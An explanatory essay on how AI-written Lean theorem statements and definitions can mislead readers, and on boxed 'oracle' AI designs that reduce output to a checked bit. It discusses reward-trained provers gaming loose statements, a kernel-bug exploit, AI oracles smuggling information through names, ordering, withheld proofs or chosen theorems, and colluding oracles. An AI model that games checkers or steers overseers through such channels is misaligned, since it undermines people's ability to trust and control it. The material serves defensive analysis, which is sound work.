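# How Formal Statements and Definitions Written by an AI Can Mislead the People Who Read Them

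## What a proof checker certifies and what a person must still read

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checks that each proof establishes its theorem. Mathematicians turned to such programs partly because human refereeing has limits. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the most efficient way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify it as a whole. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it, as The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts.

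The best known proof assistant today is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft Research. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), it has the widest following of any proof assistant. Its users share a library, Mathlib, that contains well over 100,000 definitions and more than 250,000 theorems.

AI systems now also write Lean, sometimes too much for a person to read. The Riemann Hypothesis proof that an Anthropic mathematician announced in November 2026 runs to roughly 17 million lines, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Someone who trusts the checker can skip those lines but still needs to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, which an AI may also have written. A reader misled by the theorem's wording or its definitions can end up believing something that nobody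 has proved, even when the proof is correct.

### A small theorem and its parts

The Lean text below defines oddness and proves that the square of an odd number is odd. It adapts an example from de Moura's slides *Lean*.

```
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_square (n : Nat) (h : IsOdd n) : IsOdd (n * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  subst hk
  exact ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by grind⟩
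```

`Nat` stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), `Prop` for a proposition, and `∃ k` for "there is a k such that". The first line defines an odd number as one more than twice some natural number. Everything after `by` is proof.

| Part | In the example | What Lean's kernel does with it | What a reader must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | `odd_square` | Treats it as a label | Whether the label fits |
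| Hypothesis | `h : IsOdd n` | Checks that it is well formed | Whether this is the intended assumption, and whether anything satisfies it |
| Conclusion | `IsOdd (n * n)` | Checks that it is well formed | Whether this is the intended claim |
| Definition | the line that begins with `def` | Checks that it is well formed, then applies it literally | Whether it captures the ordinary notion |
| Proof | the lines after `by` | Checks every step | Nothing, as far as truth is concerned |

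The hypothesis and the conclusion together make up the formal statement, the exact sentence that the kernel checks a proof against. The kernel is the small part of Lean that makes the final decision to accept or reject a proof. The `grind` in the last line calls a large and complicated piece of automation, but even many mistakes there would do no harm, because the kernel rechecks whatever the automation produces. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* put the kernel's size at a couple of thousand lines of code. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean's core theory is also simple enough that other people can write their own checkers for it.

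If the definition used `k` in place of `2 * k + 1`, every natural number n would count as "odd", since k could be n itself. The theorem's text would stay the same, it would still be true, and the kernel would accept it with a suitable one-line proof. A reader who saw only the theorem, with its sensible name, could not tell that it had become worthless.

A hypothesis can cause the same problem. The lecture notes give a theorem named `primes_are_odd` whose hypotheses are that p is prime and that p equals 4, and whose conclusion is that p is odd. No prime equals 4, so the theorem applies to no number, but it still compiles and the kernel accepts it.

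### What "accepted" means

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type `Nat`. Lean treats propositions as types too, and a proof of a proposition is an object of that type. Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence. The instructions after `by` build such an object, called the proof term. For the theorem above, the proof term is a function that takes a number n and a proof that n is odd, and returns a proof that n times n is odd. The kernel works out the type of the proof term and accepts the proof if that type matches the formal statement.

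That verdict depends on the definitions and the axioms. The word "odd" in the accepted theorem means whatever the `def` line makes it mean. Axioms are propositions that Lean accepts without proof. Lean checks only that an axiom is well formed, so a user can postulate a falsehood and derive anything from it. Lean itself provides three axioms, which the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* describes as consistent: `propext` (propositions that imply each other are equal), `Quot.sound` (a rule for treating equivalent objects as equal) and `Classical.choice` (a form of the axiom of choice).

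Lean also tracks which axioms each proof depends on, and the command `#print axioms` lists them. The list exposes a common gap, where a user has written `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean then continues as though the proof existed, but `sorryAx` appears in the list. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who claim a verified proof, allows only the three standard axioms. A program can enforce this rule because doing so requires no understanding of the mathematics.

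When a proof checker accepts a theorem, it has verified that the statement follows from the given axioms and definitions. It does not check whether the statement and definitions match what the author meant.

### Why the proof can go unread and the statement can't

Suppose two people submit proofs of `odd_square`, one elegant and the other forty pages long, with detours and remarks meant to flatter the reader. If the kernel accepts both, they are equally good for our purpose here, which is only to establish that the statement holds. The kernel checks everything in a proof that matters for that purpose. A mathematician who wants to understand *why* squares of odd numbers are odd will still want a readable argument.

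According to the lecture notes, the kernel certifies that the proof proves the statement, but never that the statement captures the intent. Lean cannot check the statement against the intent because the intent is outside the file, in an English sentence or an idea in somebody's head. Faster hardware or a better-written kernel would not change this.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The strictest uses comparator, a tool that compares theorem statements. Someone first writes the theorem in a trusted file, and comparator then confirms, in a sandbox and with more than one checker if desired, that the submitted proof proves that theorem. Most of what the manual says users must still trust concerns software, such as the security of the sandbox, but they must also trust that the file contains no human error and doesn't present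 the theorem misleadingly. Anyone in doubt has to examine the statement and all the definitions it refers to, with special attention to custom notation. Under the Lean community's guidelines, verifying a theorem that Mathlib doesn't already state requires that a Lean expert be able to confirm what the statement means.

The amount of reading varies widely because definitions rest on other definitions. `IsOdd`, for example, uses addition and multiplication, which are themselves defined. In practice, a reader stops on reaching a library that other people have already vetted. Mathlib contains statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis, and its maintainers have checked that these are correct translations. Someone fluent in Lean may be able to read a theorem stated entirely in Mathlib's terms in a minute. If the theorem depends on thirty new auxiliary definitions, the reader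 must check all thirty, since an error in any one of them can do what the altered `IsOdd` did.

### An untrusted prover and a single bit

These facts suggest a way to get mathematics from an untrusted AI. The AI submits a proof, and a checker runs it in isolation and returns only a pass/fail bit. People then delete the proof and any accompanying commentary without reading them. Isolation matters because Lean proofs can contain programs which, according to the manual, can perform arbitrary actions when someone builds the file. In the limiting case, which AI safety writers have discussed as a "provability oracle", the bit is the only output that ever leaves the isolated system.

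Parts of this arrangement are already in use. In *Does anyone use Comparator?*, from the Lean community's chat, Rute (2025) wrote that in the typical AI application, somebody has a target theorem and a human or an AI supplies the proof. Comparator fits that description closely. It is narrow by design, as Hanson and Böving (2026) show in discussing its inner workings in the same chat. The user names the theorems to compare and the permitted axioms, and the tool tests whether the two versions of each theorem are literally identical and answers yes or no. Böving, who develops it, was turning down requests for extra options to keep the meaning of that answer perfectly clear.

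It is much less clear what an outsider can conclude about a piece of mathematics when a proof checker accepts it. Rute (2025) complained that Lean had no clear notion of "correctness" for adversarial cases, such as a proof from a crank or an AI.

### Who wrote the statement

If a person wrote the statement before the AI saw it, the AI can't influence its meaning, and a statement comparison tool stops the AI from substituting an easier theorem. The remaining danger is that the person made a mistake. If the person had typed the faulty version of `IsOdd`, the AI could return a valid proof of a theorem that nobody wanted.

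Often, though, the person has only an English sentence, and the AI translates it into Lean. This is usually called autoformalization. The lecture notes distinguish it sharply from proof search, since a translation is easy to produce but hard to check, and a proof is the reverse. Someone who reads both English and Lean can compare the original sentence with the formal statement and judge whether the translation is faithful, meaning that it says the same thing. At the scale of AI training, nobody can do this for every statement. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof translated about a million competition problems to build its training material, and a later system, Goedel-Prover, translated 1.64 million.

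An AI can also propose a theorem of its own, in which case there is no earlier request to compare it with. The AI chooses the theorem, writes any auxiliary definitions it needs, and usually supplies the names and the English summary. A reader can check that the summary agrees with the formal text, but the AI wrote both. The reader still has to work out what the theorem means and whether it deserves attention.

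These distinctions are less clear in real projects, where a person may write the main theorem and leave an AI to fill in the definitions it uses. It then looks as though a person decided in advance what would be proved, even though most of the theorem's meaning comes from the AI's definitions.

### Honest error, exploitation and deceit

If an AI wrote the theorem about primes equal to 4, the stray hypothesis might be an unintentional error. The system may have used the value while testing and failed to remove it, as people sometimes do.

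It might also be the result of exploitation. Several leading provers are trained by reinforcement learning, with the checker's verdict as the reward. The lecture notes list AlphaProof, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 as examples. The reward is the same whether a proof uses the intended mathematics or exploits a flaw in the statement. If one system both writes and proves statements, and nothing in its training penalises unfaithful ones, training will tend to favour statements that are easy to prove, including those with contradictory hypotheses, which make any conclusion easy to prove. This can happen without the system having any view about what a reader will believe. A system can also exploit a loose statement written by a person.

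Or the system might have added the hypothesis so that a reader would believe that all primes are odd. To mislead deliberately in this way, the system must have some model of its reader.

The kernel's verdict and the Lean text are the same in all of these cases. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as how the developers trained the system and whether its mistakes consistently favor one direction. The cause matters for choosing a remedy. Honest errors are probably spread fairly evenly, so a random sample should give a fair idea of how common they are. Exploitation is concentrated where statements are loosest. A system trying to mislead readers would put its faults where it expects nobody to look, so a clean sample is only weak evidence that it isn't doing so.

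Lean's manual uses a coarser division. It calls a proof attempt honest if the aim is to create a valid proof, even if the attempt contains mistakes, and malicious if the code deliberately tries to trick the user or exploit bugs. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a sensible security rule, because a checker built to withstand deliberate attacks will also withstand mistakes. But the classification can't be used to measure how often AI systems actually deceive, since it puts an AI's careless translations in the same category as its deliberately misleading ones.

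### When the bit itself is wrong

Kernels can have bugs too. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The "disproof" was produced with AI assistance and contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False`, the proposition from which every other follows, and reported it as issue #14576. De Moura's postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the fault to a missing check. When the kernel processed a certain kind of nested data type, a parameter that the type never used disappeared before the kernel had checked it, so an ill-formed expression in that position could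 be used to prove anything. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

The usual defence is to run a second, independently written checker, on the reasoning that two programs are unlikely to share a bug. But a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, also accepted Kumar's file, because of an unrelated bug that its maintainers had only just fixed. The proof exploited both bugs by filling the spot that Lean's kernel never inspected with an expression that the old nanoda accepted. Kumar thought the timing a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, acknowledges that comparator alone gave no protection. Other release notes there list further kernel soundness bugs, some of which also got past comparator unless the user ran an external checker alongside it.

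Two checkers therefore protect less against someone searching for a proof that fools both than against accidental errors. The fault in the Collatz file was in its proof, and current versions of the kernel and nanoda fix both bugs. But such fixes don't help when a valid proof establishes a misleading statement, because even a checker with no bugs would accept the proof.

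## Why the choice of statement survives when everything else is removed

If the checker has no bugs and nobody reads the proof, the AI can influence its readers only through the statement and its definitions. AI safety writers worked through a version of this problem years before AI systems could prove hard theorems, while arguing about "oracles", hypothetical AI systems that only answer questions.

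An oracle can affect the world only through the person who uses it. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) explains that some researchers therefore hope people could safely use a very capable oracle before they know how to give an AI good values. But an oracle that understands people well could persuade its user to give it more power. Proposed controls include isolating the machine, resetting it after every question and limiting its answers to yes or no.

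### The provability oracle

*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an Arbital dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes these restrictions to their limit. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, but Bob keeps finding ways it could still do harm.

Alice's intuition is that such a system must be safer than one that acts. Bob asks how much safer, and how much usefulness she is giving up. He wants an AI that could protect the world from later, hostile AIs. An oracle could do that by writing the code for an AI that acts, but then it is no easier to build safely than the acting AI. Alice then proposes sealing the system in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob points out that the currents in the computer's transistors affect the radio waves. She adds three layers of simulation and withholds all information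 about the hardware. He replies that the system can still manipulate the human at the other end, and may learn a good deal by studying its own code even if nobody tells it about humans.

So Alice cuts the answer down to a few bits. Bob notes that the timing of the answer also carries information, so she fixes the timing. Then he asks what anyone could do with so few bits. Alice suggests asking which of two policies would better get the world out of its trouble with AI. Bob won't trust the answer, because a hostile system could choose whichever policy leads toward a future run by a hostile AI. He also thinks such a system could coordinate with future AIs without communicating with them.

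In Alice's final version, the AI outputs proofs of predetermined theorems in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard set of axioms for mathematics. The proofs go to a verifier, which outputs 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work but says it is now useless.

Alice protests that her box could settle whether the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, and could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob grants that some fields would be decades ahead. But researchers at MIRI rarely knew exactly which theorem they wanted, and when they did, they could usually settle it themselves within days. Bob guesses that the box would put their field ahead by a week or a month, because most of their work was thinking up the theorems.

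Alice then asks whether the AI could suggest theorems, for instance by showing them the form of a "tiling agent", an AI design that can build successors it has good reason to trust. That would help, but it worries Bob again. The AI might hide a decision-theory trick in the design, and his colleagues already knew of several, including some involving blackmail. An AI that can suggest theorems has "a rich output channel" and many ways to influence how people build later AIs.

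Bob's judgment about usefulness is based on one young field with few settled definitions. A number theorist with a famous conjecture, or a chip designer with a written specification, knows exactly which theorem to ask for, so a single bit can be very useful to them. But Bob's worry about suggested theorems applies in any field.

Sarma and Hay study computer algebra systems, which are programs that manipulate formulas. They show one accepting x = 1 as the solution of an equation that is undefined at x = 1, because the program simplified a fraction before solving. They argue that a larger AI could exploit flaws like this to manipulate its user with answers that are hard to verify, and they recommend connecting computer algebra systems to theorem provers. A checked proof prevents the AI from exploiting such flaws, but the AI can still choose which correct results to present.

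### What a single bit leaves open

The same design works for any problem with checkable answers. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a short certificate lets a computer confirm a "yes" quickly. The certificate is the filled-in grid if the question is whether a sudoku has a solution, and the proof if the question is whether a theorem has a proof below some length. An "NP-oracle" is a boxed AI that hands its certificate to a checker, which releases one bit and discards the certificate.

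That bit reveals only that a solution exists. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2010) described a way to recover the solution itself without letting the AI pick it. He imagined a hostile genie in a bottle whose proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might be valid and still contain an encoded threat. A filter therefore reports only whether a valid proof arrived, and always after exactly ten minutes. The owner asks a series of new genies for a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on. Once a genie succeeds, the owner asks whether a proof of that length begins with 0, then works through the remaining digits in the same way. The result is the first proof in dictionary order among the shortest the genies can find. This takes about two questions per bit. A cleverer version in the same post needs about 80 questions for a proof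 of length one trillion.

This assumes that a genie produces a proof whenever it can, which Christiano tried to ensure with rewards and punishments. He later added a note that the scheme doesn't work at all, because nobody can show that the incentives would hold. A genie can't fake a "yes", since the checker needs a real proof, but it can fake a "no" by withholding a proof it has found. If people asked for proofs of a hundred predetermined theorems, the pattern of successes and failures could carry up to a hundred bits of information.

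Breaking a question into small pieces doesn't necessarily make the answer safe. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer, when the designers trust only 5-bit messages. The designers could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. But the two oracles might collude on halves that are dangerous only when combined, unless the designers can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle.

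Christiano's procedure tries to take the choice of proof away from the AI. Any valid proof will do, so requiring the shortest one, with ties broken by dictionary order, is a good rule. The same rule applied to theorems would select a trivial one. People want a theorem that is interesting or useful, and nobody knows how to write that condition in a formal language so that exactly one theorem meets it.

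### Stripping a Lean file

Suppose an AI proposes its own theorem in a Lean file. Before anyone reads the file, a program can remove everything the checker doesn't need. It can first remove the comments, which Lean ignores. It can then remove the proof once the kernel has accepted it. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) argues that a formal proof doesn't need further review.

Names can go too. Unison's *The big idea* explains how a working programming language handles this. Unison, which is not a proof assistant, identifies each definition by a hash, a short code that the system computes from the definition's content. Before computing it, the system replaces the names of arguments with numbers and the names of other definitions with their hashes. It stores the human-readable names separately. With plain numbered labels, the odd-square example from earlier would reach the reader like this:

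```
def D1 (x1 : Nat) : Prop := ∃ x2, x1 = 2 * x2 + 1

theorem T1 (x1 : Nat) (x2 : D1 x1) : D1 (x1 * x1)
```

`Nat` stays because the AI didn't choose it.

The order of definitions that don't depend on each other is another free choice, and sorting them by content removes that choice. Unison's *Literal Hash References* describes such a rule for definitions that refer to one another in a circle. The system sorts these by their individual hashes, and the same approach would work for independent definitions.

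### Counting the choices

If an AI can choose among N outputs, its choice can carry log₂ N bits. One bit distinguishes 2 outputs and ten bits distinguish 1,024. Suppose an AI writes a file with twenty names, picking each from eight reasonable synonyms (`IsOdd`, `OddNumber`, `NotEven` and so on). Each name carries 3 bits, since 2³ = 8. Suppose also that ten of the definitions are independent of each other, and that the AI could have proved any of 1,000 theorems.

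| What the AI chooses | Possibilities | Bits | What removes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty names, eight synonyms each | 8²⁰, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 60 | Numbered labels |
| Order of ten independent definitions | 10! = 3,628,800 | 21.8 | Sorting |
| One theorem out of 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 | Neither renaming nor sorting |

The names alone could spell out any string of twelve letters, and a proof can hold far more. If one line in a thousand of the 17-million-line Riemann Hypothesis proof offered a choice between two equally good steps, the proof could carry 17,000 bits. Deleting the proof, renaming and sorting reduce the total to ten bits.

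In practice a little more than ten bits would survive, because one theorem has many wordings. The AI can write `n * n` or `n ^ 2`, or swap two hypotheses. A program can convert many of these variants to a single form, but not all of them, because no program can decide in every case whether two mathematical statements are equivalent. If the AI delivers ten of the thousand theorems instead of one, the selection carries about 78 bits even after a program sorts them, more than the twenty names did.

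These figures measure how much influence is possible, not how much harm it would do. The answer to Alice's question about two policies takes only one bit but could matter enormously. Sixty bits of synonyms may have no effect unless the names sway a reader or another AI decodes them. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "low-bandwidth oracle" that can choose only from a list of permitted answers. Its safety comes from its designers making sure beforehand that no answer on the list could lead to its escape. A ten-bit choice from such a list is very different from a ten-bit choice among a thousand theorems that nobody has vetted.

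Influence also grows more slowly than the number of options. Suppose the amounts by which different theorems would push a reader toward some decision follow a bell curve. The most persuasive of 1,000 theorems would, on average, lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the most persuasive of a million about 4.9. Choosing from a million theorems takes twice as many bits as choosing from 1,000, but increases the distance above the mean by only about half. Whether a push of that size matters depends on the decision.

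Removing the AI's choice entirely still wouldn't make the answer safe. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* points out that if nearly all cancer cures also wiped out humanity, a cure that no AI had picked would be just as deadly.

### What stripping costs the reader

Names help readers when the author is honest, though a hostile author can abuse them. For a single definition, losing the name may be an improvement. If the AI had used the faulty definition of oddness, under which every number counts as odd, the name `IsOdd` would reassure the reader, while with `D1` the reader would have to check the definition. Losing the names of thirty definitions is a worse trade, because someone who finds that `D17` depends on `D9` and `D12` has to work out and remember what each label stands for, and will probably start inventing names, some of them wrong. Unison puts the names back whenever a programmer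 opens a definition to edit it. It would take experiments on readers to find out how much a misleading name harms understanding compared with no name at all.

A program could go further and unfold the definitions, replacing each defined term with its content until only library terms remain. This works well for the odd-square theorem, which becomes "for every n, if n = 2k + 1 for some k, then n × n = 2k + 1 for some (usually different) k." Unfolding removes the auxiliary definition, and with it the AI's choice of how to divide the material into definitions.

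But unfolding can make a short text enormous. Suppose `D1` uses some library notion twice, `D2` uses `D1` twice, and so on up to `D20`. These definitions take twenty short lines, but unfolding `D20` produces 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 copies of the library notion. At ten characters per copy and 4,000 characters per page, they fill about 2,600 pages. A computer can avoid the repetition by storing each repeated piece once and referring to it by number, but each stored piece is then a definition with a numbered label again.

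Real mathematics contains far worse cases. In *The ineffable name of 1*, Mathias (1999) calculated the full length of the definition of the number 1 in the set theory textbook by Bourbaki, the shared pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians. The definition has 4,523,659,424,929 symbols, plus more than a trillion links showing which symbols belong together, and would fill over a million thousand-page books. That count treats ordered pairs as basic. The 1970 edition defines them in terms of sets, which increases the length to about 2 × 10⁵⁴ symbols.

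Most of the growth comes from Bourbaki's treatment of "there exists an x such that". Unfolding the phrase replaces every x in the formula with an expression that contains a copy of the whole formula. Mathias gives the example of a 50-symbol formula that contains x twice and y five times. With "there exists x, there exists y" in front of it, the unfolded version has 3,900 symbols. With the two phrases swapped, it has 2,400, although the two statements are trivially equivalent. So unfolding doesn't reduce equivalent wordings to a single text either. Lean handles "there exists" differently and would avoid this source of growth, though not the doubling in the twenty-line example.

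The set theorist Robert Solovay noticed that Bourbaki's definition of 1 lacks a clause, so the same pattern wouldn't work properly for larger numbers. An expert can spot the omission in the abbreviated definition, which fits in a footnote, but nobody would find it by reading the four and a half trillion symbols of the full version.

### True theorems that steer the reader

Someone who reads a stripped file can misunderstand what the AI proved, for example by failing to notice that a faulty `D1` covers every number. More careful reading would correct that mistake. But a reader can also understand a true theorem perfectly and still be steered by the AI's choice of that theorem over others, and rereading the theorem won't prevent that.

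An engineer might have to choose between two scheduling programs, A and B. A is better on three of six equally important properties, and B is better on the other three. The AI can prove all six comparisons but presents only the three that favor A. Each theorem is true and uses only familiar library terms. The engineer understands all three and installs A. In the dialogue, Bob worries about a similar case with higher stakes, in which an AI proves that some design for future AIs has an attractive property and researchers build on the design, though nobody has proved anything about its weaknesses.

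The choice of theorems can mislead the engineer even though none of the three implies that A is better overall and the engineer supplied that conclusion. Readers often take being shown a theorem as evidence of something beyond its content, for example that it is the most important result available or that nothing comparable favors the other side. This is reasonable when the person who picked the theorem is trying to help. An engineer who cared about a single property and asked for a proof of it would not have this problem, and neither would people who fixed the statement in advance.

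In the comments on paulfchristiano's post, jimrandomh warned that a hostile AI allowed to pick among several right answers would choose one that is "correct, honest, and maximally poisonous to you". He was defending the bit-by-bit procedure, which is supposed to leave the AI with only one acceptable proof. His warning applies even more to theorems that the AI proposes than to proofs, because no comparable procedure exists for theorems.

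A suspicious reader can correct for selection to some extent. If the engineer knew that the AI would report every comparison in A's favor, the three missing ones would be evidence for B. This correction requires a list of what the AI might have proved. With six properties, the engineer can write the list and ask about the other three, although a theorem may be missing because it is false, because it was too hard for the AI to prove, or because the AI deliberately withheld it. In open-ended research nobody has such a list, so the reader can't tell what is missing.

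An AI can steer readers this way without intending to deceive them. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe news aggregation programs as very weak manipulative oracles, because they deliver news that reinforces what the user already thinks. A program could learn to do that just because its developers rewarded it for clicks. Similarly, an AI trained on mathematicians' approval might drift toward theorems that make fashionable approaches look good. An AI's limitations can have a similar effect. A prover that is good at algebra and poor at analysis will give a lopsided picture of what is true, and a reader may mistake it for a picture of where the promising mathematics is.

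An AI's choice of statement can also create the evidence that seems to justify it. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those where giving an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. If an AI presents a theorem as the start of a promising approach, people may work on that approach, and their results will seem to confirm that the AI chose well. To know whether it did, someone would have to put comparable effort into an approach the AI passed over.

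The concern about deliberate steering rests on reasoning, and it is strongest for an AI that can predict its readers very well. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an arbitrarily superintelligent oracle so that a design that is safe with such an oracle will also be safe with weaker systems. They acknowledge that it isn't clear how easily an AI could manipulate people through its answers. Even a weak system, however, can cause misunderstanding with one careless definition.

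## Proved statements that say less than they appear to

A statement can use only standard Mathlib terms, each with its ordinary meaning, and still be much weaker than its name or English summary suggests. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements started at Google DeepMind, calls such statements misformalizations. It sorts them by whether the mistake arose in the translation, in details the original text left unstated, or in the original text itself. For a reader, it is more useful to know what the mistakes look like in a formal statement.

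### Hypotheses that nothing satisfies

If three different positive whole numbers add up to 15, their product is at most 120. Suppose that whoever types this fact into Lean drops a digit:

```
theorem product_bound (a b c : ℕ) (h0 : 0 < a) (h1 : a < b)
    (h2 : b < c) (h3 : a + b + c = 5) : a * b * c ≤ 120 := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

The smallest possible sum is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so no numbers meet the hypotheses. The command `exfalso` discards the conclusion, and `omega`, a tool for integer arithmetic, derives a contradiction from the hypotheses. Logicians call such a statement vacuous. The earlier theorem about primes equal to 4 is another example.

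Each hypothesis looks reasonable on its own, and the conclusion looks plausible too. The problem is in how they combine, which is easy to spot with four conditions on small numbers but hard with a dozen conditions on a network protocol.

The best check is to find an example that meets every hypothesis. For the intended theorem, 4, 5 and 6 would do, and Lean can confirm this. Someone who can't find an example can replace the conclusion with `False` and run an automatic prover. If the prover succeeds, the statement is vacuous. If it fails, the statement may still be vacuous, because the prover may not be good enough to show it.

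Sometimes nobody knows whether anything satisfies a theorem's hypotheses. For example, mathematicians have proved many theorems about odd perfect numbers (odd numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors) without knowing whether any exist. If none exist, all of those theorems are vacuous, but they mislead nobody, because everyone in the field knows this.

### Quantifiers in the wrong order

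The extreme value theorem tells us that a continuous function on a closed interval reaches a highest value somewhere. In Lean, where `∀` means "for every" and `Set.Icc a b` is the interval from a to b with its endpoints, the conclusion should be:

```
∃ x ∈ Set.Icc a b, ∀ y ∈ Set.Icc a b, f y ≤ f x
```

Swapping the two quantifiers gives a theorem with a one-line proof:

```
theorem extreme_value (f : ℝ → ℝ) (a b : ℝ) (hab : a ≤ b)
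    (hf : ContinuousOn f (Set.Icc a b)) :
    ∀ y ∈ Set.Icc a b, ∃ x ∈ Set.Icc a b, f y ≤ f x :=
  fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl (f y)⟩
```

The statement "for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x)" allows a different x for each y, so the proof picks x = y and observes that f(y) ≤ f(y). The statement therefore holds for every function, even one with no highest value, such as 1/x on the numbers above 0 and up to 1. In English, "wherever you stand, some point is at least as high" is easy to mistake for "some point is the highest".

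A reader who doubts the order of the quantifiers can compare it with a trusted version. The *extreme value theorem* page on nLab, an online mathematics reference, puts "there exist" before "for all". When Monticone (2024), in *Weierstrass Extreme Value Theorem*, asked the Lean community whether Mathlib contained the result, another user pointed to `IsCompact.exists_isMinOn`, the version for lowest values. The comparison can also mislead, because nLab's version for continuous functions leaves out the condition that the space contains at least one point, which mathematicians take for granted. Mathlib's version needs this condition, since an empty space counts as compact but a function on it has no highest value.

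A new theorem has no trusted version to compare it with, but the short proof above contains a clue, because it never uses the continuity hypothesis `hf`. Lean warns about unused hypotheses. If people delete the proof unread, they lose the clue unless a program first records which hypotheses the proof used. A system trying to mislead could also defeat the warning by mentioning `hf` in a step that does nothing. It is safer to delete the hypothesis and have a separate prover attempt the statement again. If the prover succeeds, the theorem holds for all functions, not just continuous ones, so either the result is remarkably general or the statement contains a mistake.

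*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) includes swapped quantifiers among the ways a statement can drift from its source, and proposes comparing what each version implies. The real theorem implies that f has an upper bound on the interval, while the swapped conclusion gives no such bound. However, the paper's formal definition of faithfulness requires only that the axioms prove the two statements equivalent. Both versions here are theorems, so a strong enough prover can prove each one and therefore prove them equivalent. The swapped version would then count as faithful. In practice the paper's program spends at most 30 seconds on each proof and may not find this one, but then the result depends on the prover being too weak. It would be sounder to drop the continuity hypothesis and check whether the two conclusions are equivalent for an arbitrary function, which they aren't.

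Brackets and the placement of variables can have the same effect as a swap. Erdős problem 1054 (numbered as on a website that catalogues Paul Erdős's problems) is whether a certain ratio f(n)/n takes arbitrarily large values. *Formal Conjectures* shows an early version in which a misplaced bracket changed the question to whether the ratio *equals* infinity for infinitely many n. No ratio of positive whole numbers is infinite, so the answer is trivially no. In problem 944, about colouring graphs, the Lean text fixed the set of vertices before the question of whether a suitable graph existed, when it should have allowed the graph as many vertices as needed.

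### Extra hypotheses and weaker conclusions

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is one of the oldest open problems in mathematics. Lean accepts this:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n)
    (hp : Nat.Prime (n - 3)) :
    ∃ p q, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ n = p + q :=
  ⟨3, n - 3, Nat.prime_three, hp, by omega⟩
```

The added hypothesis `hp` assumes that n − 3 is prime, so n is the sum of 3 and a prime. The theorem isn't vacuous. It applies to 8, for instance, because 5 is prime. Asking for an example that meets the hypotheses therefore doesn't expose the problem. A few small examples could even be reassuring, since the theorem covers 24 of the 49 even numbers from 4 to 100, but it covers only about 16 percent of the even numbers up to a million. The right test is to pick a case that the intended claim should cover, such as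 12, and try to apply the theorem to it. That fails because 9 isn't prime.

The collection's statement of Erdős problem 124 also contained an unintended hypothesis. Boris Alexeev gave the statement to Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic. By luck, Aristotle found a proof that didn't use the extra hypothesis, so the result still held. Nguyễn (2025) shared the news in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread in the Lean community's chat. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a maintainer of Mathlib, replied that the first step was to have someone who knew the Erdős problems confirm the statement.

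A conclusion can also be too weak because it lacks a condition. Erdős problem 728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, where a and b each exceed a fixed fraction of n, and a + b exceeds n by more than a constant times log n. (The product of all whole numbers from 1 to n is n!.) As written, the problem is trivial, because if a = n, both products equal n!b!, and b can be as large as anyone likes. The intended question also requires a + b to be below n plus a slightly larger multiple of log n. With a = n, b would then have to exceed a fixed fraction of n while staying below a multiple of log n, which is impossible for large n. The English source also lacked this condition, so even a perfect translation would have produced a trivial Lean statement.

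### Values where ordinary mathematics has none

A Lean function must return something for every input of the right type. Where ordinary mathematics leaves an expression undefined, Mathlib usually assigns it a conventional value. All of these are provable:

```
(1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0
(3 : ℕ) - 1000 = 0
∑' n : ℕ, (1 : ℝ) = 0
```

The second line holds because natural numbers can't be negative, so subtraction stops at 0. The third is the infinite sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which doesn't converge. These conventions cause no contradictions and save library authors many side conditions. They cause trouble only when a reader assumes an expression has its ordinary meaning.

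Suppose a specification for accounting software requires `credits - debits = 0`, where both amounts are natural numbers and subtraction stops at zero. It permits credits of 3 against debits of 1,000, even though it appears to require that the books balance. Either using integers or requiring `credits = debits` fixes the specification.

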